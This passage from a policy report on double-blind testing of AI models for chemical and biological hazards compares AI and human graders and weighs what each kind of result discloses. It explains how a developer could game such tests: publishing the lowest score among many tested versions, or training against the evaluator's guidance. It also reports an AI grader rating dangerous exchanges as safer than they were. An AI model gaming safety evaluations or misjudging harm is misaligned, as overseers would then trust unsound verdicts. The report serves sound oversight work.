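Multiple-choice answers don't need an expert to grade them, but they show little about whether a model could guide someone through a long task. Written answers show more, but an expert has to grade them, and that expert needs a clearance if the questions are classified. In the 2026 pilots, the evaluator's own staff decrypted and graded the answers, which works only if the developer agrees to let full answers leave the enclave.

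An AI grader inside the enclave would spare people from reading dangerous material, but it may judge harm differently than human experts do. *FUSE* (2026) compared one with three specialists in chemical and biological safety, who separately scored 50 answers for harm from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had written them. The specialists' average scores were 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3, and the AI grader's was 60.4. If the agreed limit had been an average of 50, the answers would have passed with any of the three specialists but failed with the AI grader.

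The AI grader agreed most closely with the specialists on the most harmful answers. But in a second set of 50 exchanges, it rated the models' behavior as much safer than it was, and the error was larger for more dangerous exchanges. *FUSE* claims only that the grader's ranking of results is usable. That may be enough to compare two models, but deciding whether a model meets a pass mark requires accurate scores.

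Human graders need checking too, since one of the three specialists was consistently stricter than the others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report how closely their graders agreed and whether they compared any AI grader with people. Evaluators can publish this information without revealing any questions, and a developer that cannot read the graded answers should ask for it.

### What each kind of result gives away

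The more detailed a result is, the more useful it is and the more it can expose:

| Result | What it is good for | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Applying a rule agreed in advance | Very little from a single test |
| Total score | Showing how close the model came to the limit, and comparing models | Small differences between versions |
| Scores by topic | Showing the developer roughly where the problem lies | Which topics the evaluator considers important |
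| Full transcripts | Finding faults in the questions, the grading or the set-up | Hazard data and details of how the model works |

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how easily chance could have changed the result. Suppose a model fails if it answers at least 60 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a true success rate of 55% will still fail about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% will pass about 12% of the time. Reporting the score with a margin of error would let readers see when a result was close.

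Repeated tests let a developer choose which result to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best scorer. In a dangerous capability test, a developer could instead publish the lowest score. If 27 versions each had a 60% chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly, and their errors were independent, the lowest score would typically be about 50, even though no version was safer than the others. The developer could do this without seeing any of the questions, as long as it received a score for each version. Readers of a result should therefore ask how many versions were tested.

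The evaluator also learns a little more about the model from each repeat, much as Marleau and colleagues feared an inspector might over repeated warhead inspections. A failed AI test carries a different risk, because if the verdict became public, people looking for dangerous help would know which model to try.

Transcripts are the most useful result for finding mistakes, but also the hardest to share. Charnock and colleagues warn that transcripts may contain details of particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They suggest removing sensitive passages that are not central to the result, or restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security.

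### Acting on a verdict that few people can check

A developer told only that its model failed may not know what to fix. It could delay the launch or tighten safeguards across a whole subject, which would also block legitimate scientists. The government could offer more specific guidance, like the list of risk indicators the nuclear agency gave Anthropic. But guidance precise enough to help the developer fix the problem may also help it train for the next test.

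For ordinary audits, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication. When the test questions are classified, the company cannot have the full report. Although it can still correct a mistake about which model version it supplied, it cannot point out a wrong answer in an answer key it has never seen.

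Either side can therefore dispute a result without being able to prove its case. Reports that follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* would at least leave less to dispute, because they would state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and whether anyone wrote these conditions down beforehand. They would also include any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

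A developer can sometimes give an evaluator a short assurance instead of a secret document. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This gave METR some reason to think it had not missed something the company already knew, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Outsiders have even less information. They cannot compare a verdict with the standard used to reach it while the US government's testing framework remains unpublished. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. If a government institute ran the test itself, it would need another body to vouch for its work.

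### Accreditation and intermediaries

Bucknall and colleagues propose a scheme for accrediting evaluators. They see an early form of it in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed plan, in which auditors would earn certificates at several levels, with extra endorsements for specialist fields. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise them, much as an American board oversees the auditors of public companies. It would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor.

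Their plan also grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of its four levels matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. This matters when reading a double-blind result because, even if an enclave protects the questions perfectly, the evaluator may still depend on the developer's word about the model.

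The lead author works at AVERI, the institute that ran one of the 2026 pilots and would presumably want accreditation itself. The plan still acknowledges that audits could become a formality and that there may not be enough qualified auditors. Companies can also put pressure on auditors they pay, so the plan calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

Accreditation is also a better measure of an evaluator's general competence than of the quality of a particular test. A certified evaluator can still write a bad question, and in a double-blind test the developer will not see the question to catch the error. Bucknall and colleagues also consider using a neutral third party, which could inspect the questions, answers and model, then tell each side what it needed to know. It might confirm to the developer that the answer key was sound, and to the evaluator that the test was run on the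 right version of the model. This would need no new technology, but it would put both sides' secrets in one place, where a single leak could expose them all.

Both plans are harder to apply when the evaluator is a government. Brundage and colleagues designed theirs for private auditors. An accreditation body would need clearances to examine a classified test, and the government under review would be the one granting them. Mingyan Liu's proposal to use federally funded research centres avoids part of this problem. But the centres depend on the government, so a developer in a dispute with a federal agency might not see them as neutral.
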